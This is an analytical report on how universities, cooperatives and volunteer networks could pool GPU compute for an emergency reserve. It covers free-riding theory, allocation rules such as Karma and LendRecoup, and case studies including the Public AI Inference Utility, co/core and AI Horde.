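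Not all of that slack would be useful in an emergency. The NRP's GPUs range from the RTX 2080 Ti, an old gaming card, to recent data-centre chips, and are spread across dozens of campuses. A thousand idle cards in seventy buildings are a poor substitute for the tightly connected chips that Kimi K3 needs. They could run many copies of a smaller model, which might be enough to translate documents.

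In 2025 the NRP did not have fair-share scheduling. Its scheduler served jobs in order of arrival, and the staff had only begun to experiment with software that could add quotas and fair-share rules. The platform had grown to 1,400 GPUs by relying on owner privileges, usage limits and requests for good behaviour. This may have worked because a GPU was usually free somewhere, and serving jobs in order of arrival causes few arguments when people rarely have to wait.

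### Pledges to the LHC grid

People who borrow others' idle machines cannot plan a year ahead. Particle physicists have to, because the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN produces far more data than CERN can process alone. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid spreads the work over more than 150 computing centres in about 40 countries. National laboratories and universities own most of the centres, and their governments or research agencies pay for them.

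The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid relies on capacity pledged by funding agencies. Each year the large LHC experiments estimate how much processing, disk and tape they will need. A panel of experts, the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, checks the estimates and how the experiments used their previous capacity, then reports to a review board that includes the funding agencies. The agencies pledge specific amounts of capacity for the coming year, and the grid publishes accounts that compare what each centre delivered with what it promised.

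A pledge makes spare capacity predictable enough to plan around. It also separates the people who request computing from the people who check the requests, much as peer review does for NAIRR, but here the checkers report to the funders who own the capacity. Enforcement is the weak point, because the agreement behind the grid is not legally binding and an agency that misses its pledge mainly faces embarrassment in front of the others.

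In particle physics, the risk of embarrassment seems to be enough to make agencies keep their pledges. They already pay for the experiments, their own scientists want the results, and the same officials meet every year. A pool meant to protect courts and newspapers would have a much vaguer goal, and its members might disagree about whether an emergency existed. Still, each member could pledge to release, say, 16 GPUs within a day, and an outside group could test once a year whether the machines became available. The LHC's yearly cycle would be far too slow for an emergency, so members would have to make these pledges in advance.

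### The regional consortia of 2026

American universities are now forming regional consortia to share AI computing. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), an association of more than 110 institutions, has tried to set out how these consortia should work. In March 2026 it held an NSF-supported workshop in Washington on state and regional hubs. Governance was one of the topics, according to CASC's *Envisioning NAIRR State and Regional Hubs* (2026).

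CASC's *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* followed in July with a fuller framework. It names four things that lasting collaborations share: a sustained reason to collaborate, agreement among the institutions that the effort is worthwhile, long-term funding, and governance that members trust. It also describes several ways to organise the machines. Members can share a building, as several do at a computing centre in Massachusetts, or run one system together, as a Rocky Mountain consortium does. In Oklahoma, institutions keep their own machines and share part of them. This arrangement protects each member's independence but makes it harder to make the different systems work together.

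CASC asks consortia to represent every institution, define roles clearly, keep decision-making bodies small, have a way to resolve conflicts, and maintain continuity when leaders change. These requirements are sensible, but two of them conflict, because a consortium of fifteen universities cannot give each one a seat and also keep its board small unless some members speak for others. CASC does not say which members should give up a seat, how many votes a large contributor should have, or whose jobs should run first. It does insist that smaller institutions help set priorities, and it considers arrangements where they only consume services to be hosting rather than collaboration.

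CASC also concedes that shared governance is slower than deciding alone, but considers the delay worth accepting because even rich universities struggle to get enough GPUs. This is a reasonable view for research, though CASC represents the computing centres that would run these collaborations and so has an interest in them.

Empire AI in New York has published unusually specific rules for sharing its Alpha cluster. Arias explains in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* how ten institutions share the cluster's 192 GPUs. No institution can use more than 96 at once, and no researcher can run more than 30 jobs at a time. The scheduler recalculates the queue order every hour. Fair share can add up to 50,000 points to a job's priority, waiting time up to 10,000 and job size up to 5,000, so an institution that has overused its share cannot make up for it just by waiting.

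The 96-GPU limit prevents one university from taking the whole cluster, but two busy ones could still fill it. One university could run Kimi K3 on the recommended 64 chips without exceeding its limit, though this would take up a third of the shared cluster. Arias mentions a target share for each institution without listing the shares or explaining who sets them. Outsiders can therefore see how the scheduler ranks members but cannot check the shares it starts from.

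Much less is public about the newest consortium. Fifteen universities in ten states announced the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium at a White House science summit on 8 October 2026. SI stands for super intelligence, according to the University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*. Albertson (2026), in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, lists the founders, including the University of Texas at Austin, Texas A&M and Vanderbilt, and says they have already invested about $1 billion in total.

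The billion dollars is what the members had collectively invested before the launch, and Albertson does not say how much of it, if any, they will share. The announcement gives the consortium's purpose and membership but no voting rules, shares of capacity, order of priority or terms for leaving. The universities may have agreed on these privately, or they may not have settled them yet. The announcement is compatible with an arrangement like the NRP, in which each founder keeps priority on its own machines, or with one in which founders give up much more by handing their machines to a common board.

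More consortia are likely to follow, because NSF has launched a programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs to support groups of colleges and universities that share AI resources. NVIDIA, which is taking part, says the groups can choose their own machines, cloud computing or a mixture. In its description of the programme, the company discusses training, regional industry and economic growth, but does not say who will decide which member's work runs first.

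## Why do members contribute too little, and how common is it?

A new consortium also has to persuade its members to pay for machines. A university that joins fourteen others might hope that the rest will buy enough for everybody. If every member thinks this way, the consortium ends up with too little compute, even though they would all have been better off paying.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it because each of them weighs what they would give up by contributing against only their own share of the benefit.

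### Olson's argument in numbers

Suppose a unit of capacity costs its contributor 1 and yields a total benefit of 4, which the members share whether or not they paid. A member that receives 40% of the benefit gains 1.6, so it contributes, while a member that receives 5% gains only 0.2 and does not. In general, a member contributes if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is a quarter. Fifteen equal universities would each gain about 0.27 from a unit, so none would provide it, and the group would miss a net gain of 3.

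A pool with one large member does better but still buys too little capacity. In a hypothetical pool, one member gets 40% of the benefit, twelve get 5% each, and a second unit of capacity is half as useful as the first.

| | Cost | Gain to the large member | Gain to each small member | Gain to the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Second unit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |

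The large member buys the first unit and stops, although the second is worth twice its cost to the pool. The twelve small members could split the cost of the second unit, paying about 0.08 each and getting 0.1 each in value. But each would do better if the other eleven paid, and those eleven would still get slightly more than they paid.

Large members therefore tend to contribute more than their share, which gives them bargaining power. If the large member left and took its unit with it, it would lose a net gain of 0.6, while the small members would together lose 2.4. The large member can ask for priority or seats on the board in return for staying.

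The members could instead sign a contract to pay in proportion to their benefit. A member who gets 5% of the benefit would then pay 0.05 towards the first unit and get 0.2 back. But each member's share is hard to work out, because anyone who expects to be billed has a good reason to understate how much they benefit. Olson's remedy was a "selective incentive", a private benefit that only contributors receive. In a compute pool, this would most obviously be time on the machines.

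### Hours and readiness

That incentive works for GPU-hours, since a university that needs 1,000 of them has to pay, whatever the other members do.

Preparing to respond to an abuse of power is much harder to fund. It requires spare machines, a model that already runs on them, and staff who can hand both over to a newspaper or a court at short notice. The whole country benefits regardless of who pays, so Olson's arithmetic applies in full, and each member's share of the benefit is probably far smaller than 5%.

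Rules that ration hours do not encourage members to set aside chips for emergencies. Fair-share scheduling compares a member's recent use with its entitlement, so a university that has never set any aside can have a perfect score. Credits for lent hours would not reward chips held in reserve either, unless the pool also gave credit for machines that stood idle.

A pool could add the cost of keeping machines in reserve to the price of its compute hours. If it kept a tenth of its machines free, and idle machines cost as much as busy ones, hours on the rest would have to cost about 11% more. Members who value the reserve might accept this. Others could rent similar hours from a commercial host that keeps no reserve, and if they left, the surcharge would rise for those who stayed.

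Selling emergency cover directly, such as by charging the newspaper a yearly fee for guaranteed access, is also awkward. The pool would have to turn away a court that had not subscribed, during the kind of crisis the pool was built for. If everyone expects it to relent, few will subscribe.

### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that real groups often manage shared resources better than this kind of reasoning predicts. Garrido-Merchán contrasts her work with Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders will ruin a shared pasture because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom pointed out that Hardin's pasture was open to anyone. Many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems have a known group of users who make their own rules, and some have lasted for centuries.

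She used these cases to identify eight principles that durable institutions tend to follow and failed ones tend to violate. Most of them suit a pool with known members better than an anonymous network.

| Ostrom's principle | Pool with known members | Anonymous network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Good fit: a membership list and an inventory of machines | Poor fit: anyone can join, perhaps under several names |
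| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contribution | Good fit: fees or pledges | Partial fit: software has to measure each contribution |
| Users can help change the rules | Good fit: a board or a members' vote | Poor fit: one person may hold many accounts |
| Monitors answer to the users | Good fit: usage logs that members can inspect | Partial fit: automatic checks, which the organisers usually run |
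| Penalties that rise with the offence | Good fit: a warning, then lower priority, then suspension | Poor fit: an offender can return under a new name |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Good fit: a committee that knows both sides | Poor fit: the two sides may be strangers |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Depends on the government | Depends on the government, though there may be no single office to close |
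| Several layers of organisation in large systems | Good fit: campus, region and country | Partial fit: teams and projects |

For a pool, the most demanding of these is probably the link between use and contribution. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has clear boundaries but lacks this link. In September 2026 it announced the *Inference Portal*, which gives only its recognised developers and maintainers access to language models and limits each person's use with a budget. The cloud company Scaleway donates the computing, so the supply depends on its goodwill rather than on members' contributions.

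Ostrom's principles also fit GPU-hours better than readiness. Garrido-Merchán defines the resources Ostrom studied as ones where one person's use leaves less for others and where keeping people out is difficult. GPU-hours are easier to manage because a pool can easily refuse a job. Protection against abuse falls outside this definition because protecting one citizen does not leave less protection for others. The nearest parallel in Ostrom's cases may be the labour farmers had to contribute to maintain irrigation canals. But a farmer who skipped the work could lose water, whereas a university that skips its contribution to an emergency reserve would not notice any loss.

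### Free-riding on Gnutella

The classic measurement of free-riding comes from Gnutella, a network launched in 2000 on which people shared music and other files directly between their computers. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled the network's messages over 24 hours and found that about two-thirds of the 33,335 computers they counted shared no files. After allowing for computers whose network settings could block sharing, they put the figure at almost 70%. Among the computers that did share, the top 1% supplied nearly half of all responses to searches.

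Later studies disagree about whether this improved. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, used a much faster program to list 2.2 million computers in one day in June 2005. Only 15% of those they contacted shared nothing. They compare this with 25% in a 2002 study of Gnutella and 68% on a rival network, eDonkey, and suggest that faster connections and encouragement from the software's makers had reduced free-riding. However, they could contact only about 410,000 of the computers, and the rest, many of them behind firewalls, may have shared less. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, concluded the same year that the network's overall performance was getting worse.

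There is no standard rate of free-riding to use when planning a compute pool. File-sharing is also an imperfect guide to sharing compute. Unlike sharing a song, lending a GPU means paying for electricity and losing the use of the GPU in the meantime, which suggests that people would share less. On the other hand, users of the file-sharing network Gnutella risked copyright lawsuits, which people who lend GPUs for research generally do not.

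The concentration of supply may matter more than the share of users who give nothing. Gnutella kept growing despite its free riders, but Adar and Huberman warned that free riding made it vulnerable, because an opponent could shut it down by stopping the few users who supplied most of the files. A government could shut down a compute pool the same way if a few donors owned most of the machines.

### Who volunteers computing power?

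Volunteer computing is closer to pooling AI compute. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes the software that most volunteer computing projects use, which Anderson's team at Berkeley developed. People install a program that processes jobs for scientists in the background. Studies suggest that 5% to 10% of those who learn about volunteer computing take part. The rest still benefit from any discoveries, so at least 90% are free riders in Olson's sense.

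Keeping volunteers has also proved difficult. Early projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, attracted about a million people during a burst of media coverage from 1999 to 2001. By 2018 the number of users had fallen to around 200,000. The first figure may include people who soon lost interest, so the fall in active users could be smaller than 80%. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own version of the software, but none produced a significant lasting increase. Anderson's explanations include a lack of publicity and a confusing number of separately branded projects.

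The people who remained contributed a lot, running about 700,000 devices, or three to four each, with 560,000 GPUs among them. Anderson estimates that a large project spent about $100,000 a year on computing that would have cost $42 million to rent from Amazon.

Olson's theory predicts almost no volunteers, because one person's share of the benefit from a scientific discovery is close to zero. Volunteers evidently have other motives, such as an interest in the science or a place on BOINC's leaderboards, which rank them by points for completed work. BOINC checks results before awarding points, because points create a temptation to fake the work. Olson's theory therefore seems too pessimistic about whether anyone will contribute, but roughly right that few people will.

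Volunteers would be a poor source of emergency capacity for large models. Their machines come and go, and BOINC was not built to finish a job as fast as possible. Anderson also considers volunteer computing poorly suited to work that needs a lot of memory or constant communication between machines, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs both.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

Comparable long-run figures for AI networks are scarce, but early figures exist for the Public AI Inference Utility, which lets anyone use open models from public institutions on donated machines. It launched on 2 September 2025 together with Apertus, a model built by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. In its first week, it had more than 15,000 users and over 40 volunteers, or roughly one volunteer for every 375 users. The volunteers gave their time, while about six organisations provided the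 machines.

Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports a compute allocation of more than 115,000 GPU-hours for that September, across 20 clusters in at least five countries. This equals about 160 GPUs running continuously for the 30-day month. "Allocation" means that donors had made the hours available, and users may have consumed far fewer.

The donors included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the smaller cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, AI Singapore, and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. The clearest accounts concern AWS. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a plan for 24 A100 GPUs in Zurich, costing about $124,000 in credits over three months. Running continuously, they would have supplied about 17,000 GPU-hours a month, or 15% of the September allocation. This implies a price of roughly $2.40 per GPU-hour. At that price, the whole September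 allocation would have been worth about $270,000.

Money for staff and other costs came from elsewhere. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Metagov runs the Utility, with funding from Mozilla, the Center for Cultural Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. *About the Inference Utility* (Public AI, 2025) also mentions advertising subsidies and says Public AI hopes governments and institutions will eventually provide stable support.

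The AWS plan ran to the end of November 2025, though the credits lasted far longer than Public AI had projected, which it attributes to efficient chip use, careful traffic management and a move to cheaper hardware. Around then, the Utility began to use AWS machines with ordinary Intel processors, with Intel's support. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* (Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues) reports that the small version of Apertus now runs on these machines, while the 70-billion-parameter version still needs GPUs.

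The service has kept running since its launch. Jourdan and colleagues report thousands of daily users, although they work for AWS, Intel and Public AI and have an interest in its success. Public AI's *Try Apertus* shows that the Utility added version 1.5 of the model in July 2026, and lists much the same partners as at the launch, plus Intel. It is unclear how much each partner still contributes. The terms for developers seem to have tightened a little. Hugging Face (2025), a platform for sharing AI models, announced free access in September 2025, with a limit of 20 requests a minute for people who signed up directly. By February 2026, according to Sanders and Schneier, developers paid a nominal price, and Public AI was considering advertisements and subscriptions.

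Olson's theory explains this pattern quite well. A few large contributors support thousands of users because they benefit enough themselves. The Swiss computing centre gets an audience for a model it helped to build. AWS and Intel get publicity and perhaps customers, and the article by Jourdan and colleagues ends by inviting readers to contact an AWS sales team.

These motives are good enough for launching a Swiss language model. They would be weaker if a newspaper wanted to use the machines to investigate a government, since several donors are public bodies and the companies sell to governments. The Utility has some protection because it can send requests to machines in different countries. In the autumn of 2025, it moved most of its traffic to Zurich for a week so that the Apertus team could give a demonstration there. If one donor left, the Utility could probably move that donor's traffic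 to the others, if they had room and were willing.

### A cooperative that charges dues

Metagov has also started a paid service, the Inference Cooperative, whose members choose their own dues. The minimum is $5 a month, and many pay $15. Whatever they pay, members each get one vote and $15 of monthly credit for running models, and they can buy more credit. A member who pays $5 and uses the full credit therefore takes out $10 more than they put in. It would take two members who pay $20 and also use their full credit to make up the difference.

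By a strict definition the $5 member is free-riding, but the members have agreed to this arrangement, and the credit limits how much each can use. It works as long as enough people pay for more than they use. It could fail if heavy users joined for the cheap credit and light users left. The cooperative acknowledges that its prices will have to change as use grows, and it lets its members decide how, as Ostrom would have advised.

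Schneider (2026), a founder of Inference Cooperative, argues in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that inference suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use, so the founders need no large sum at the start. He is probably right about hours, since the cooperative offers models from several outside providers and can pay for what its members use. The cooperative's *Compute Working Group* describes a group of members who look for better infrastructure and put proposals to the rest.

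By contrast, somebody has to pay for readiness before anyone uses it. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, and keeping that many free for a year means setting aside about 560,000 GPU-hours. This would cost $1.3 million at the price AWS's plan implies. That price is for A100s, which are older chips, so the true figure would be higher. At the $6 to $10 an hour that Sanders and Schneier assume for the chips that trained Apertus, it would be between $3.4 million and $5.6 million. Even $1.3 million would take a full year's dues from about 7,400 members paying $15 a month. A surcharge of $1 a month would cover it only if the cooperative had about 110,000 members, and each of them could avoid the surcharge by going elsewhere.

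## Can accounting rules repay members who lend capacity?

Members are more likely to lend a machine they are not using than to pay for one that nobody uses, provided they can get the hours back when they need them. Fair-share scheduling gives them little assurance that they will, because hours lent a few months ago barely affect today's queue. Researchers have designed accounting rules that keep a longer record, and two public networks, co/core and AI Horde, already use simpler rules.

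### Nine units for three members

Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, illustrate the problem with three members who each own one unit of capacity per round and want six units in total over three rounds. Two are steady users who want two units every round. The third wants nothing for two rounds and then six units at once, as a lab might before a deadline.

Suppose the pool divides each round's three units as equally as the requests allow and keeps no record of earlier rounds.

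| Member | Wants in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Gets in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Total | Total if it kept its machine to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady user 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Steady user 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Waiting member | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The waiting member lends two units and gets neither back. The steady users take the whole benefit of sharing, although the waiting member is no worse off, since it would also have had only one useful unit alone. In larger pools, the gap between members with the same average needs can grow in proportion to the number of members.

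The three usual tests of a sharing rule don't detect this problem, and memoryless equal sharing passes them all. A rule is Pareto efficient if nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. Here, that means no unit is idle while a member still wants it. A rule satisfies sharing incentives if every member does at least as well as it would with only its own machines. It is strategyproof if no member can gain by misstating its needs.

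Zahedi and Freeman therefore add another property, credit fairness. Under a credit-fair rule, every member has a credit balance that starts at zero. It rises when others borrow the member's capacity and can fall only when the member borrows. The pool's total credit can never grow. A member's fair share in any round is its own capacity plus its credit, or minus its debt. No member may receive more than its fair share while another member who wants more is still below its own.

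### Karma and LendRecoup

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a remedy. As Zahedi and Freeman describe it, the scheme guarantees each member a fixed fraction of its own capacity and gives the rest first to whoever has received least so far. Members gain credits when others borrow their donated capacity and lose credits when they borrow. If the guarantee is half a unit, the waiting member in the example gets two units in the last round, and the steady users finish with 3.5 units each.

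Karma can, however, penalise a member who has never borrowed anything. Suppose members A and B own one unit each. In the first round, A uses its own machine and B's sits idle, so A owes B nothing. In the second, both want two units. Karma with a guarantee of half gives A 0.5 units and B 1.5, because B has received less so far. Over the two rounds A gets 1.5 units, when it could have had 2 by staying out of the pool.

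LendRecoup, which is Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, avoids this by counting only lending and borrowing. After each round, the pool adds a member's own capacity to its balance and subtracts what the member received. In a shortage, the pool first meets requests up to each member's fair share. Anything left goes to the members who have received least relative to what they own. In the original example, the accounts run like this:

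| Member | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady user 1 | Credit 0, gets 1.5 | Credit −0.5, gets 1.5 | Credit −1, gets 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Steady user 2 | Credit 0, gets 1.5 | Credit −0.5, gets 1.5 | Credit −1, gets 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Waiting member | Credit 0, gets 0 | Credit +1, gets 0 | Credit +2, gets 3 | 3 | 0 |

By the last round, the waiting member's fair share is its own unit plus two units of credit, so it gets all three. The steady users' debts cancel out their own units.

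The steady users now get exactly what they would have had alone, and the waiting member takes the whole benefit of sharing, though the result looks fair. The steady users did gain something by getting some of their units earlier, but a university that found joining a nuisance might still not bother. A round with no capacity would also be a serious problem for a member that ran a live service, such as a model that reporters use every day. Karma's guarantee would at least leave that member half its machine.

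LendRecoup also depends on debtors staying in the pool. The steady users could leave after the second round without repaying what they borrowed. The paper's model excludes this because it assumes fixed membership, but a real consortium would need to limit debts or make departing members settle them.

Zahedi and Freeman tested the rules on records of a Google computing cluster from May 2011. They ran 50 simulations, each with 50 members and 500 rounds of 15 minutes, and gave every member capacity equal to its average demand. Under LendRecoup and equal sharing, no member did worse than it would have alone. Under Karma, about 36% did, though the worst-hit member lost only about 4% on average. Members used the machines equally fully under all the rules, so the rules differed only in how they divided machine time among members.

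Karma did better on a different measure of fairness. After adjusting for how much capacity each member owned, the worst-off member received 41% as much as a typical member under Karma, 26% under LendRecoup and 8% under equal sharing. When Zahedi and Freeman compared members by how much they gained over working alone, LendRecoup scored slightly higher than Karma, at 87% to 83%. Members of a pool therefore have to decide what to equalise before choosing a rule.

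The test is encouraging but narrow. Each simulation covered about five days, too short to show whether members would trust a balance built up over a year. Every member also contributed as much capacity as it needed on average, so the test excluded small colleges with no machines and any other members that use more than they contribute.

The theory also treats all units as identical, but GPUs differ. Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that one model trained 1.39 times as fast on an RTX 3090 as on the slowest card in their comparison, while another trained 2.15 times as fast. An hour on the better card is therefore worth more to some borrowers than to others, and borrowers may exaggerate how much it speeds up their work. In one of the paper's examples, based on an existing trading system, a user who claims a speed-up of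 2.8 when the true figure is 2 gets 1.22 units of work instead of 1.18, while another user gets 1.35 instead of 1.41.

### What each rule gives up

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be strategyproof, credit fair and Pareto efficient all at once. A rule is anonymous if it does not depend on who the members are, so two members with identical records are treated the same. It is an open question whether a rule that is not anonymous could have all three properties.

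The proof uses another pool of three members with one unit each, this time over five rounds. One member, here called the schemer, pretends to need nothing in the first round.

| Member | Wants in rounds 1 to 5 | Gets if everyone is honest | Gets if the schemer hides its first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 (total 4) | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 (total 4.5) |
| Rival | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 (total 5) | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 (total 5) |
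| Third member | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 (total 6) | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 (total 5.5) |

If everyone is honest, the rival borrows only the third member's unit in the first round, so the third member has credit in the second round and gets the spare unit as repayment. If the schemer hides its request, the rival borrows from both the schemer and the third member. Those two then have identical records and requests, so an anonymous rule has to split the three units equally between them.

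The rival is also deeper in debt and still owes a unit in the fifth round, when it competes with the schemer. That debt cancels the rival's own unit, so the schemer gets all three. The schemer gives up one unit at the start and gains one and a half later. The extra half comes from the third member, who did nothing wrong.

Each step follows from credit fairness, Pareto efficiency or anonymity, so any rule with those properties rewards this lie. A pool can have any two of the three main properties, and each choice has a different cost:

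- Equal sharing without a record is strategyproof and Pareto efficient, but members who lend may never get anything back.
- Leaving all members on their own machines is strategyproof and credit fair, but it wastes the idle time that pooling was supposed to use.
- LendRecoup is credit fair and Pareto efficient, but members can sometimes gain by lying.

For a consortium of universities that know each other, LendRecoup's weakness is probably the easiest to tolerate. To exploit it, a member must forgo computing it wants now and predict what the others will need several rounds later. Conference deadlines make some of those needs predictable, but a member that guesses wrong loses real work. Simpler lies don't help, because under LendRecoup no member can get more in the current round by misstating its request for that round.

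### co/core and AI Horde

co/core, which launched in its current form in June 2026, lets people with spare Macs run open models for each other. It comes from Graze, a company that builds tools for the technology behind the social network Bluesky. A member of Graze's team had named the project and worked on the idea years earlier. The launch post presents the new version as an experiment in making AI harder to switch off, and points to the suspension of two Anthropic models that month. Each new user receives a million tokens, and each token pays for roughly one of the small pieces of text that a model processes. When somebody runs a job, 95% of the tokens they spend go to the owner of the machine. The other 5% go into a pot, which co/core pays out to active users at the end of each month.

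Graze borrowed the token from two mutual-credit systems, the Swiss WIR bank, founded in 1934, and the more recent Sardex in Sardinia. In mutual credit, members trade by recording debts and credits with each other, so one member's credit is another's debt. LendRecoup's balances work the same way, so they always add up to zero. The monthly payment follows the Rochdale cooperative tradition, in which shops return part of their surplus to their customers.

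AI Horde has run since 2022 on volunteers' GPUs, which generate images and text for anyone who asks. AI Horde's *Kudos* explains that every job has a price in points, also called kudos, and that the volunteer whose machine does the job earns that amount. Volunteers also earn a little for every ten minutes that their machines are online. Users with more kudos get a higher place in the queue, but people with none can still use the service.

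AI Horde's pricing partly deals with the problem of unequal machines. Its founder, who writes as dbzer0, explains in *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* that a small neural network predicts how long each job should take, with 96% accuracy, and prices it accordingly. co/core uses a simpler price of about one token per piece of text. If that price applies to every model, owners have little reason to run large ones, which produce text more slowly and so earn less per hour.

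Only AI Horde has a substantial record of use. Its *Our Mission* reports more than 170 million images and 250 million text requests since 2022. According to dbzer0, the network averaged 356,378 images and 45,248 texts a day in March 2023. It now handles tens of thousands of images and hundreds of thousands of texts a day, so image use has fallen by more than 70% and text use has grown at least fourfold. Kudos may have had little to do with either change, since volunteers leave most of what they earn unspent and many would presumably lend their machines anyway.

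The evidence on co/core is much thinner. Its Product Hunt launch page, *co/core*, showed 32 followers, and 44 people had starred the project's code on GitHub by late July. Neither number measures use, whereas Graze's own criteria for success include daily use over many days and machines that stay connected. Bell, in *The logical destination of LLMs*, expects networks of this kind to remain small and appeal mainly to enthusiasts. There is some precedent for this. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026) describes CPUsage, a start-up also from Portland that began sharing spare processing power in 2011 and ran out of money in 2014.

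### Hoarding and inflation

Kudos never expire, so a volunteer who lent a GPU heavily in 2023 can still go to the front of the queue. This rewards old loans much better than fair share does, but it also lets volunteers keep a high priority for years after they stop lending. Spending kudos lowers a user's priority for later jobs, which is another reason to hoard them.

So far hoarding seems to have done little harm. According to AI Horde, most of the requests it fulfils come from anonymous users, who have no kudos. These users would wait much longer if volunteers suddenly spent their saved kudos, perhaps because a commercial service had shut down.

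Inflation is built into AI Horde because volunteers earn the full kudos for a job even if the user has none to spend. dbzer0's original design, described in *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde*, deducted the kudos for such jobs from a shared anonymous account, whose balance fell ever further below zero. AI Horde tells volunteers that they can always get back as much effort as they contribute, but it could not keep this promise to all of them at once. However, kudos only determine a user's place in the queue, so relative balances matter more than the total supply. New kudos gradually reduce the advantage of old balances, which helps to offset hoarding.

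Inflation could do more damage to co/core, because a token is supposed to buy a fixed amount of work. A Mac that produced 20 tokens a second would need about 14 hours to work through one newcomer's grant of a million tokens. If 1,000 people joined and 50 of them connected such a Mac, the machines would have to run continuously for almost 12 days to honour the starting grants. This is manageable if people join gradually, but after a sudden loss of commercial AI, many would probably join at once and few would bring machines. Silicon Florist also mentions weekly token "refreshes", which would add to the problem if they create new tokens.

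*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes how food banks bid for donated food with credits called shares, which they cannot trade for money. The winners pay their bids, and at the end of each day the system redistributes those shares instead of creating more. Bidding also lets a food bank show how badly it needs something, whereas LendRecoup treats every request as equally urgent. But the system repays food banks for waiting, so a compute pool would still need a way to reward members for bringing machines.

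AI Horde rewards people for being online, which could be useful in an emergency because it encourages them to keep machines ready. Credit fairness rules out such a reward. Members lose credit only by borrowing, and the pool's total credit cannot grow, so when nobody uses more than their own capacity, nobody can gain credit, even for keeping a machine ready all day. A reserve also violates Pareto efficiency, because reserved chips stay idle even when a member wants them. To have both a reserve and fair accounts, a pool could first set aside the reserve, perhaps a tenth of every member's machines, and apply LendRecoup to the rest.

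### Extra accounts

co/core users sign in with a Bluesky handle, so someone with ten handles could claim ten million tokens. If they also owned a Mac and could direct the jobs to it, they could move 9.5 million of those tokens into their main account and lose only the 5% that goes to the pot. They would need to run the jobs or fake them, and a pool can make faking harder by checking that the work was done.

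The monthly payment may give people another reason to open extra accounts, depending on how co/core divides the money. According to Graze's launch post, the money goes to all active users, but a team member on Product Hunt describes payments in proportion to use. If every account received an equal payment, somebody could collect more by splitting their activity among a hundred accounts, which wouldn't work with proportional payments. Verifying that each account belongs to a different person would help, but people could still lend or sell their accounts.

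People who open accounts to use AI Horde are less of a threat to it, because anyone can already use it for free and a new account starts with only about 25 kudos. Its problems have come from people trying to earn kudos dishonestly. In 2023 it offered kudos for rating images, and some users wrote bots that rated at random. When dbzer0 added a test to block bots, the number of ratings fell immediately. After a separate attack on the text service, dbzer0 limited new users to three machines each and capped the number of machines per internet address.

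AI Horde also bans the sale of kudos, though users can give them away. In *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, dbzer0 argues that a cash market would attract so many scams that the developers would have no time to improve anything else, and is prepared to end all transfers to prevent such a market. This is a reasonable precaution for a network of strangers, but a consortium of fifteen universities would need it much less because it already knows its members and can bill them.

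### People without machines

Accounting rules repay people who lend, so they tend to exclude people who have nothing to lend. On co/core, someone without a Mac can spend the first million tokens but then depends on the monthly pot, unless the weekly refreshes add more. The pot contains 5% of what users spend. Even if all of it went to people without Macs, they could use no more than about 5% of the network's work in the long run.

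If co/core divides the pot in proportion to use, each user gets back 5% of what they spend. Someone who starts with a million tokens and owns no machine could then spend about 1.05 million before running out permanently. Equal payments would give light users more. In a month when 500 active users spent 100 million tokens, each would receive 10,000, enough for roughly 7,500 words of English. Equal division is therefore better for people without hardware, but it is also easier to cheat.

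In theory, they could look for better terms elsewhere. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* quotes co/core as saying that anyone can set up a different exchange on the same open standard, with its own prices and membership. But only one exchange existed at launch, and anyone starting another would have to persuade owners to accept less in return for their work.

AI Horde is far more open to people without machines, who can use it anonymously and for free. Their requests come last, though, and can time out when the network is busy. They can also get some priority by donating money. AI Horde's mission page says there is "no way to buy priority", but its kudos page says that donors receive kudos as a thank-you. These kudos are transferred from those earned by the core developers' own machines, so they do not add to the total number of kudos. The donations are needed because kudos repay volunteers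 for GPU time but do not pay for the central servers that connect them to users.

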